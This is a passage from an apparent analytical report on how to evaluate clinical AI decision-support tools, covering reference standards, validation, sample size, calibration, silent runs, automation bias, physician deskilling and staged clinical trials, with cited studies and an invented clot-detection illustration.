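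A bone marrow study shows how easily careful people fall into this practice. In *Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network*, Mori, Kaji and colleagues (2020) built a model to detect neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, with too few granules. This is a sign of myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood disorders. Two specialists labelled 1,797 single-cell images from 35 smears. The researchers found that some of the model's apparent errors were actually the specialists' errors, so they showed the specialists the misclassified images with the model's raw output, let them correct their labels, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle. (The paper gives five rounds in its methods section and three in its results.) The specialists changed more than 10% of the disputed labels.

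The researchers measured a final accuracy of 97.2% by cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four. The cycle was a sensible way to clean up training data, but it has several faults as a test. The specialists re-judged only the images on which they and the model differed, and they could see the model's answer. The engineers tuned the model on the same images in every round. They also divided the data by image and not by patient, so cells from one smear could appear in both training and test sets. Because 1,663 of the cells did not have the defect, a program that labelled every cell normal would have scored 92.5%. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that the review was not independent and that they have not compared the model with outside specialists. The model's true accuracy could be close to 97%, but their design cannot establish that.

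### Labels that a language model helped to write

The same problem now arises in benchmarks for language models. MedCalc-Bench is a public set of questions that test whether a model can compute a medical risk score from a patient's notes. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes and ordinary scripts to calculate the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) recomputed the answers to its 1,047 test questions with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without showing it the original answers. They ran it five times on each question and normally kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. On this evidence, at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or belonged to questions that could not be answered from the notes. In one case a haemoglobin value had been used as albumin, and a script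 for a coma scale counted one item twice.

Here, errors in the original labels made the tested models look less accurate. Four leading models of early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against those labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Label errors unrelated to the tool lower its measured accuracy, while errors that the tool shares raise it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors could affect the new labels, because five runs of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way. A tested model that misread the rule in that way would be marked correct.

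Three physicians then answered 50 questions, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels in 37 cases and the old ones in 10. But the researchers had picked the 50 from the questions on which the two sets of labels differed most, and no physician checked those on which they agreed. The result is evidence that the new labels are better than the old ones, but it doesn't show how accurate they are over the whole benchmark.

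### When the experts disagree

Only one physician answered each of those 50 questions, and another might have answered some of them differently. The eight lung pathologists, for instance, agreed only moderately without AI (kappa 0.55). When no later test can show which answer is right, as is often the case in triage, researchers have to build a standard from conflicting opinions.

One way to set the standard is to have several experts classify every case alone and use the majority classification. No one expert can dominate the result, and another team can repeat the procedure. But a vote of two to one counts the same as three to none, and a scale with many categories may produce no majority. Experts from one school can also share a mistake, just as five runs of one model can.

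Adjudication, in which the experts discuss a disputed case or a senior colleague decides it, is better at correcting slips, because one reader can point out something on the slide that another overlooked. But the most senior opinion may simply win. The two bone marrow specialists reached all their labels by discussion, so nobody knows how often they would have differed. It is legitimate to adjudicate only the cases on which the experts differ, but not to re-read only those on which the tool and the physician differ. The FDA accepts using the result of a first comparison method to decide whether a second is necessary, provided that the new test's result plays no part in the decision.

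The remaining option is to report the disagreement without resolving it. When no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one, the FDA recommends reporting positive and negative percent agreement with a named comparator. These are calculated like sensitivity and specificity, but they measure agreement rather than accuracy. This is the most candid option but the least useful to a hospital, because two readers can agree and both be wrong. Agreement also changes with the mix of patients. When the FDA lowers the prevalence in its example from 23% to 7%, positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. Statistical models can estimate accuracy without a reference standard, but different models may fit the data equally well and give very different estimates, so the FDA asks for a range of results.

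*High Time for Pathology AI* suggests supplementing expert consensus with special stains, molecular tests, or the patient's outcome. Where such evidence exists, even for part of the sample, it should probably take precedence over expert opinion. Where it doesn't, the best compromise seems to be for experts to read each case independently and then resolve disagreements under a rule fixed in advance, as long as the researchers also publish the original readings. Those readings show how many of the tool's "errors" fall within the range of expert opinion.

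A study gains little beyond convenience by dropping the disputed cases, since a suggestion matters most for those patients. It can instead calculate accuracy twice, counting the disputed cases first as positive and then as negative. The FDA offers this option for a test's own equivocal results, and it works equally well for disputed cases.

### Patients and hospitals the model has not met

A model can learn the peculiarities of individual patients, so no one whose data went into building it should be in the test. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) requires this separation for the data used to adjust the model's settings as well as the data used to train it. The data have to be divided by patient, so if the man of 62 had come to the department twice, both visits would have to go into the same set.

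Testing a tool on separate patients from the same hospital doesn't show how it performs with other scanners, laboratories and record-keeping habits. Marti-Bonmati, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for artificial intelligence clinical impact in oncologic imaging*, therefore call for a further set of cases from other centres and scanners. The lung pathology model performed modestly worse elsewhere, as is usual. Its AUC for telling benign from malignant biopsies was 0.970 at its home hospital and 0.916 at another. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Many developers never check for such a drop. *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis*, a review of 34 studies, found that 94.1% had a high risk of bias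 in how they tested the model, typically because they lacked outside data.

### How many patients, and how common the condition is

In the illustration, the tool finds 90 of the 100 patients with a clot. Another 100 patients would have given a somewhat different count, and the 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The score method, which the FDA uses in its examples, gives an interval of about 83% to 94%, so the tool might miss anywhere from one clot in six to one in seventeen. The interval for specificity is narrower, about 88% to 92%, because it is based on the 900 patients without a clot.

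To narrow the interval for sensitivity to plus or minus 3 percentage points, the maker can use the approximate formula

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity (0.90), d is the margin (0.03), and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The answer is about 384 patients *with the condition*. At a prevalence of 10%, the study needs about 3,840 breathless patients to find them, nearly four times as many as in the illustration. Few developers seem to do this sum. The review of eye-image software found a sample size calculation in 22% of the studies.

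Prevalence matters again when the tool moves to a new setting. The table shows the invented tool in the emergency department and in a clinic where 2% of patients have a clot, with sensitivity and specificity at 90% in both.

| Illustration: 1,000 patients in each place | Emergency department, 10% | Clinic, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Found by the tool | 90 | 18 |
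| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Positive suggestions that are right | 50% | 16% |
| Patients needed for ±3 points on sensitivity | 3,840 | 19,200 |

A physician in the clinic would see more than five false alarms for every real clot. A maker could avoid the very large study in the last row by adding stored cases of the disease, but the share of correct suggestions in such a sample would not show how often suggestions are correct in the clinic. Studies with equal groups have the same problem. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* used 25 patients with each of two cancers, so any predictive value from that sample applies only where the two are equally common.

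### Calibration and subgroups

Like the categories, the scores lose their meaning in a different setting. Suppose the tool is well calibrated in the emergency department, so a score of 0.34 means a 34% risk. If clots look the same in the clinic but are rarer, a patient there with the same findings has a risk of only about 9%. The maker would have to recalibrate the scores and test them again. Collins and colleagues recommend checking calibration with a graph that plots the estimated risk against how often the condition occurred, with a smooth curve fitted to individual patients' data. A single summary number would not show that a tool is accurate for low risks but overestimates high ones.

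An average can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. After revising their kidney model, Kwong and colleagues reported its results by sex, side of the body, make of ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys. Specificity varied more, from 48% for swelling on the left to 60% on the right. For girls, the paper gives a sensitivity of 100% with an interval from 100% to 100%, but they had only six obstructed kidneys in the data, and the score interval for six out of six starts at about 61%. Subgroup results need their own intervals and ideally a sample size planned for each group. To estimate the invented tool's sensitivity to within 3 points for each sex, the maker would need 384 men and 384 women with clots.

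### What a study report should contain

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist by Collins and colleagues, is one of two reporting standards that apply. It has 27 main items and covers models that estimate the probability of a condition or a future event. Researchers have to describe the intended users and patients, the source of the data, how they defined the outcome, whether they blinded its assessors and, if the outcome requires interpretation, who those assessors were. They must also justify the sample size, explain the threshold, compare the test population with the training population, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They should state whether the data and code are available and who funded the study.

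*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD, an older standard for such studies, to AI. The FDA took its definition of a reference standard from STARD. The liver cancer study's compliance statement gives an idea of what STARD-AI asks for. It covers who was eligible, the reference standard, how the researchers ran the test, the model's inputs and outputs, and the accuracy measures. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* criticises STARD-AI for its length and for not giving researchers detailed instructions. The clot tool arguably falls under both standards, since it produces a probability and then a yes-or-no answer.

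Following either checklist does not make a study good. Collins and colleagues state that theirs does not prescribe methods or measure quality. But a report that follows it lets readers find the study's faults. None of the 34 cancer studies mentioned above reported following the TRIPOD checklist.

### The silent run

The last test before physicians see any suggestions is a silent run on live patients, which can reveal failures that earlier tests miss. The kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of its original data, but only 0.50 in a silent run on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, when it classified every kidney as obstructed.

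Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the model was failing because the new patients were younger than those in the original data and more often had the obstruction on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones PNGs, and the AUC recovered to about 0.85 after the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs. Since they had now used these patients to repair the model, they retrained it on all the data and held a second silent run on 711 new kidneys, where its AUC was 0.91 but its specificity was only 54%. No study on the stored images would have revealed the format problem, because those images were all JPEGs.

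*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what to examine at this stage: missing data, calibration, subgroups, changes in the patient population, delays, and how often patients are of a kind the model was not built for. A silent run also records physicians' classifications without the tool's influence, which is no longer possible once the tool goes live. These classifications are still not a reference standard. The physicians in the illustration miss 20 of the 100 clots, and if the study treated their classifications as the truth, it would count any of those 20 that the tool found as false alarms.

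*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against clinical evidence gathered on the spot. This check is easy for some outcomes, such as length of stay. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Clinicians did not see the predictions, and the hospital's records later showed the actual stays. Checking a diagnosis requires the scans, follow-up or panel described above, for patients the tool cleared as well as those it flagged.

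No formal guidelines for silent runs exist, but McCradden, London and colleagues are writing guidance through their project, CANAIRI. Their paper *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) presents silent runs as a source of local evidence on performance, equity and safety. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden would like them to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. Mandatory silent runs would catch failures like the one in the kidney model. But because clinicians don't see the output, a silent run cannot directly show how the tool would change their decisions.

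## How physicians respond to right and wrong suggestions

Two rates describe how physicians who see the suggestions improve or worsen the classifications. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong suggestions that they change to the right category. The wrongful revision rate, o, is the share of right suggestions that they change to a wrong category.

### Final accuracy from three rates

A confirmed label is right if the tool was right and the physician left the suggestion alone, or if the tool was wrong and she corrected it. If a is the tool's own accuracy, the two cases make up shares of a(1 − o) and (1 − a)c of all patients, so

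final accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

In the illustration, the tool is right for 900 of the 1,000 breathless patients, so a is 0.90. Suppose that physicians wrongly revise 5% of the right suggestions and correct 40% of the wrong ones. They keep 855 right suggestions, wrongly change 45, and correct 40 of the 100 wrong ones, which gives 895 right labels. The physicians alone got 935 right and the tool alone got 900, so the combination does worse than either.

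To get back to 935, the physicians would have to correct 80 of the 100 wrong suggestions, twice as many as they do. The table shows how much this depends on the wrongful revision rate.

| Illustration: tool right for 900 of 1,000 patients | Right labels if c = 0.40 | c needed to match physicians alone (935) |
|---|---|---|
| o = 0 | 940 | 0.35 |
| o = 0.02 | 922 | 0.53 |
| o = 0.05 | 895 | 0.80 |
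| o = 0.07 | 877 | 0.98 |

Each percentage point added to the share of right suggestions that physicians reject (o) loses nine correct labels, while each point added to the share of wrong suggestions that they correct (c) gains only one, because there are nine right suggestions for every wrong one. With a fairly accurate tool, rejecting right suggestions can do as much damage as missing wrong ones, though discussions of safety tend to concentrate on the missed errors.

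As with the tool alone, the total does not separate missed clots from false alarms. If c and o are the same for patients with and without a clot, the assisted physicians find about 90 of the 100 clots, compared with 80 without the tool, but raise about 95 false alarms instead of 45. A department that is especially worried about missed clots might accept the extra false alarms, but it would want c and o measured separately for the two groups of patients.

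### Acceptance against accuracy

The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that physicians leave unchanged, and it can be calculated from the software's log without a reference standard. In the illustration, physicians accept 855 right and 60 wrong suggestions out of 1,000, so the acceptance rate is 91.5%. They revise the other 85, correcting 40 wrong suggestions and introducing errors into 45 right ones.

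If all 85 revisions had been corrections, 985 of the 1,000 labels would be right, and if all 85 had been new errors, 815 would be right. The agreement rate would be 91.5% in both cases, because it measures only how often the physician and the tool end up agreeing. A rise in the rate may mean that the tool has improved or that physicians have stopped checking its suggestions.

### How a reader study measures the rates

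To find c and o, researchers need cases with a reference standard and physicians who have seen the suggestions. In the crossover study of lung pathology by Guo and colleagues, eight pathologists each classified all 658 cases, from four diagnostic tasks, with and without the tool. Each pathologist is compared with themselves, so a difference in the results cannot come from one group having better pathologists or easier slides.

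Pathologists who read the same cases with and without the tool may remember them the second time. To limit this, Guo and colleagues left a four-week washout period between the two readings, shuffled the cases, and randomly chose which pathologists would start with the tool. They also analyzed the first period alone, before anyone had seen a case twice. The tool multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.48 in that analysis and by 2.31 in the full one, so memory probably explains little of the benefit.

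*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) did not randomise the order of the readings. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees classified 100 images of eardrums without a tool, then classified them again three months later with one, so anything the trainees learned in between counts as a benefit of the tool. Of the readings where the clinician was right the first time and the tool agreed, 33 (about 4%) were wrong the second time. The tool can hardly have caused these errors, so some changes from right to wrong happen because doctors read the same image differently on different days.

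Wrong suggestions from a good tool are rare, which makes the correction rate, c, hard to measure. The lung tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and if all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, those 120 readings come from only 15 cases. By the sample size formula used earlier for sensitivity, estimating a correction rate of 0.40 to within 10 percentage points requires about 92 wrong suggestions, and the invented tool would need about 920 patients to produce them.

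Researchers often get round this by planting wrong suggestions, which makes the study somewhat less realistic. A reader who sees three errors in ten cases may trust the tool less than one who sees a single error, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The overall accuracy in such a study also means little. If half the suggestions were wrong, the physicians in the illustration would score 67.5%, a figure no real department would see. The two rates transfer better to other settings, since a hospital can put them into the formula with the tool's actual accuracy.

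The analysis has to account for variation between readers and between cases. If ten physicians read the same 100 cases, their 1,000 answers are not independent, because a careless reader errs on many cases and many readers get a hard case wrong. A multi-reader, multi-case analysis allows for both kinds of variation, so its confidence intervals apply to other physicians with other patients. Yi and colleagues allowed only for variation between images. They acknowledge that leaving out the differences between clinicians may understate the uncertainty. This is a serious limitation for their conclusions about professors, because the study included only three.

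### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias, which the FDA gives as a reason for regulating software used for urgent decisions, is clearest in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

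| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the correction rate, and even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. All three groups also departed from about one in five right suggestions, so they were not simply copying. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of right ones.

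Guo and colleagues had each pathologist's unaided answer to the same case, so they could separate errors the tool caused from errors the pathologist also made without it. Of the 120 readings with a wrong prediction, 26 (22%) ended in the right diagnosis and 93 (78%) in the tool's wrong one. The 78% overstates automation bias, because the tool tended to fail on slides that pathologists also got wrong. In 81 of the 93 readings, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the tool. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right and then adopted the tool's wrong answer.

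A pathologist may confirm a tool's wrong suggestion because she abandoned her own right answer or because she could not read the slide. The mistake reaches the patient either way. A warning against trusting the tool too much may help in the first case, but it will not help in the second. A hospital whose physicians are 80% accurate in general therefore cannot assume they will correct 80% of the tool's errors, because those errors are a selection of the hardest cases.

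Non-specialists and junior trainees seem to agree with wrong AI output more often, and all users seem to defer more as the output becomes harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents against deference. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the study had only 20 residents, who worked from written descriptions instead of images.

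In Yi and colleagues' study, more experienced physicians did not always use the tool better. When the tool's answer differed from their first answer, professors switched to it 66% of the time, against 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. Yet professors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5% of all their readings, against 2% for senior residents and 4% for junior ones. When professors rejected the tool's answer, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases. With the tool, the senior residents scored 93.8% and the professors 89.7%.

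Physicians can also rely on a tool too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard Medical School. The group's model had a higher AUC on chest x-rays than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar attributes this to the radiologists giving the output too little weight, which in this report's terms is a high o.

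*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of AI assistance varied widely among 140 radiologists on 15 chest x-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain, and weaker readers did not consistently gain more than strong ones. Whether the model was right did matter, since its errors made the radiologists worse. The average effect across readers can therefore be close to zero while individual physicians gain or lose a good deal.

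### Where assistance helps

Assistance helped a great deal in both the lung and ear studies. The table shows them alongside the illustration. For the real studies, the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the answer counts in each paper.

| | Tool alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with tool | c | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, lung pathology | 97.7% | 83.2% | 91.7% | 22% | about 7% |
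| Yi and colleagues, ear images | 95.0% | 64.1% | 90.1% | just over 50% | about 8% |
| Illustration | 90.0% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 40% | 5% |

The real clinicians wrongly rejected more right suggestions than the invented physicians did, and the pathologists corrected fewer wrong ones, yet the real clinicians became more accurate and the invented physicians less so. Both real tools were far more accurate than their users, so even using their suggestions poorly improved accuracy. The invented tool makes more errors than its users, who would have to catch most of them to benefit. For the same reason, less experienced readers tended to gain more from the real tools. Junior pathologists improved by 12.5 points and senior ones by 4.4, while junior ear residents improved by 32.2 points and professors by 11.0.

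Neither team matched its tool, however, though the gap between tool and clinician is probably narrower in practice. Yi and colleagues left out entirely normal ears and kept only images on which two specialists had agreed, which removes hard cases. Their readers also saw only still images and had no patient to examine. The lung study used frozen-section slides, which surgeons wait for during an operation. Pathologists had found these slides uncertain, which lowers the unaided score.

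Studies of language models show the same pattern with more variation. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when physicians had access to GPT-4, although the model scored well by itself. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the same written cases and scoring with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The model gave its own analysis, set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 physicians scored 75% with conventional resources such as PubMed, 82% when the model gave its opinion after they did, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The model alone scored 87%.

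The improvement is plausible, but part of it may come from having more time and another look at the case, because the 75% is the score of the same physicians' first answers, before they got a second opinion. In that group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial included no planted errors, so it gives no estimate of c.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, pooled such studies and found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone. Most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases, not from consultations in which the physician is still gathering information (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). In a trial in Kenyan primary care, a generative tool improved clinicians' decisions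 but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*).

### Learning from what happens to patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested in two experiments whether physicians discover a tool's faults by watching how their patients fare. In the first, 105 physicians recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI system had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

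The classification did not predict how well the drug worked, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, and their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51.0 for the "low" group.

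The rating for the "low" group is almost exactly right, probably because physicians treated about half of these patients and could compare them with the rest. In the "high" group they left only about three of the 30 untreated, so they had almost no one to compare the treated patients with. Their treatment choices also made the labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the "low" ones, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug, which worked equally well in both groups.

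In the second experiment, physicians did not have that excuse. Another 118 did the same task with a useless drug. 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They had failed to notice that the drug had no effect and that the labels were meaningless.

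Vinas and colleagues are cautious about generalizing this result. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other facts about the patients and didn't know whether anyone had validated the system, so following it at first was reasonable. Physicians in practice know more, but the feedback they get is far worse than the immediate and complete feedback in the experiment. If the man of 62 goes home with a clot that both the tool and the physician missed, he may come back to a different hospital or not at all, and the physician will never connect the outcome with the suggestion. The experiments are more useful as evidence against relying on experience to expose a tool's errors than as a measure of how often real doctors follow wrong advice.

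An alternative is to show physicians the system's errors before they start using it. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians' susceptibility to advice, suggests a calibration period with a library of test cases that reveal the system's strengths and weaknesses, but does not specify how this should work in practice.

### Who answers first

The simplest change a maker can make is to hide the suggestion until the physician has given her own answer, as the German screening programme does with its safety-net alert. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement.

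Everett and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. The group that saw the model's answer first scored 3 points higher overall than the group that answered first. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the trial had the power to detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

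The two findings are compatible. Seeing the suggestion first makes a physician more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong, so it lowers both o and c. In the illustration, if it lowered o from 0.05 to 0.03 and c from 0.40 to 0.30, the number of right labels would rise from 895 to 903, but 70 of the tool's errors would get through instead of 60. An experiment with an accurate tool and no planted errors will therefore tend to favour showing the suggestion first, and one that counts missed errors will tend to favour having physicians answer first. A department has to choose between more right labels and fewer missed errors, and if its physicians are there as a safeguard, they should answer before seeing the suggestion.

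*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared the two orders, and accuracy improved with both. But the physicians who answered first were junior specialists, while those who used the system throughout were residents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of order from the effect of training level.

When physicians answer first and the tool can read their answer, it may repeat that answer instead of checking it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who went first pasted their own diagnoses into the model along with the case. Although the model was instructed to disregard those diagnoses, its list contained all three of them in 48% of a sample of cases, against 3% when the model went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this influence as helpful or harmful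 depending on what the clinician had entered. The invented clot tool would avoid the problem as long as its inputs were vital signs and the nurse's entry, but not if its maker added the physician's notes.

### Options, confidence, explanations and reasons

The FDA's third criterion favours software that lists several options over software that names one. There is some evidence that a list helps physicians consider more options. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested a system that sets out several treatment pathways and the conditions under which each applies. In the study, 250 physicians wrote 2,250 treatment plans, and an expert panel had decided in advance what a good plan should contain. The plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with a tool that retrieved reference material,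 and 66.3 with the pathway system. The largest gain was in the range of pathways physicians considered.

The score gives credit for mentioning alternatives, however, which favors a system that lists them. Several of the researchers also work for the company that developed the system. The study did not compare a list with a single suggestion from the same system, so it does not show whether a list makes physicians more likely to reject a wrong category. In the emergency department, a ranked list would at least remind the physician that a breathless patient may have pneumonia or heart failure, but it would take longer to read.

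There is better evidence for showing physicians the model's confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, as they could in a clinic. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, its confidence as a numerical rating and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

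The researchers took the rating from the average of three other language models, not from the model's own estimate of its confidence. The result is therefore evidence for an independent warning signal, but it does not show which part of the display caused the effect, or that displaying uncertainty is always useful. In Rajpurkar's study of 227 radiologists, assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, while uncertain predictions made performance worse. He proposes showing a prediction only when the clinician is unsure, and letting the model read the cases on which it is confident. The second step would go beyond suggesting classifications. For the man of 62, whose score was 0.34, the findings support marking the suggestion as weak, or perhaps not showing it.

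Explanations have not reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong recommendations. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reaches a similar conclusion from recent studies, and adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the Columbia experiment, physicians deferred most when they saw a language model's explanation before making their own judgement.

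This may be because a physician can find an explanation convincing even when the conclusion is false. A heat map on an x-ray shows which part of the image affected the output, and a paragraph of fluent text gives grounds for the conclusion, but either helps her only if it contains something she can check against the patient, such as a blood pressure she knows the nurse entered wrongly. This is a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, which relies on the physician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation.

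Some systems ask physicians for a reason when they override a suggestion. There is little direct evidence on the effect of this. In Everett and colleagues' trial, every physician had to write down the findings for and against each diagnosis, so the trial cannot show what effect the writing had. If physicians have to give a reason only when they disagree, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, and both o and c would probably fall, much as they do when the suggestion comes first. Asking for a reason in both cases would avoid this imbalance, but it would take time with every patient, and busy physicians may well start reusing a stock phrase.

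### Loss of skill

All these experiments last hours or weeks, and the physicians in them trained without the tool. After years of use, physicians may become worse at classifying on their own, and so worse at correcting the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

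The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of six points in a few months was alarming. But the study was observational. In a response to the paper, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures, but it may be long enough to form a habit of waiting for the software to point something out, which might disappear just as quickly.

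Even a modest loss of skill would distort judgements of whether a tool helps. If the number of patients that physicians in the illustration got right unaided fell from 935 to 900, they would need to correct only 45 of the tool's 100 errors, instead of 80, to match their unaided performance. The tool would seem closer to being worthwhile, although it had not improved and patients would be worse off whenever it was out of service.

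Trainees may be at greater risk, since they could fail to acquire the skill at all. Yi and colleagues raise this worry about their residents, who gained most from the tool and were most often wrong when they rejected its advice. When junior residents rejected it, their final answer was right in only 8 of 48 cases. Finding out whether trainees fail to acquire the skill would take a study that follows them over years and tests them without the tool.

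## Running a clinical trial of the tool

The experiments on physicians' responses mostly used stored or written cases, in which a wrong answer harmed nobody, so they do not show how a tool changes the care of real patients. Wang and colleagues, for instance, left the effect of their lung cancer system on treatment, workload and patient care to later prospective studies. In a clinical trial, physicians see the tool's suggestions while treating patients. Researchers should start with a small trial, because a tool can make physicians less accurate, as it does in the illustration.

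### From a supervised study to a randomised trial

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) divides the evaluation of clinical AI into steps that resemble the phases of drug testing. Developers test the model on stored data and then in a silent run. The model's suggestions first affect care in a small live study, comparable to phases 1 and 2. A large comparative trial follows, corresponding to phase 3, and the last step is monitoring in routine use.

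In the invented emergency department, the small live study might involve a handful of physicians, with a senior colleague reviewing every patient the tool clears before the patient goes home. The team would learn whether the suggestion appears before the physician decides, how often the nurse's entries are missing, and what physicians do when they disagree with the tool. The team would also have to decide in advance what would stop the study, such as a missed clot that the physician says she would have investigated without the suggestion.

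Vasey and colleagues regard a comparison group as optional at this stage, because a small study can rarely show whether care has improved. It is more useful for estimating how often the outcome occurs and how much physicians differ, which are both needed to plan the large trial. It can also show how long physicians take to get used to the tool. Their trust in the tool changes with experience, so outcomes counted from the first day of a trial may partly reflect unfamiliarity with it.

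The randomised trial then tests whether patients do better with the tool than without it. If the small study took place in one department, researchers would ideally repeat it in several others before the trial, since staffing and record systems differ. Many tools have not reached this stage. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that 8 of 20 studies had evaluated a tool in live or prospective use, and that most studies took place at a single centre.

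### What researchers have to report

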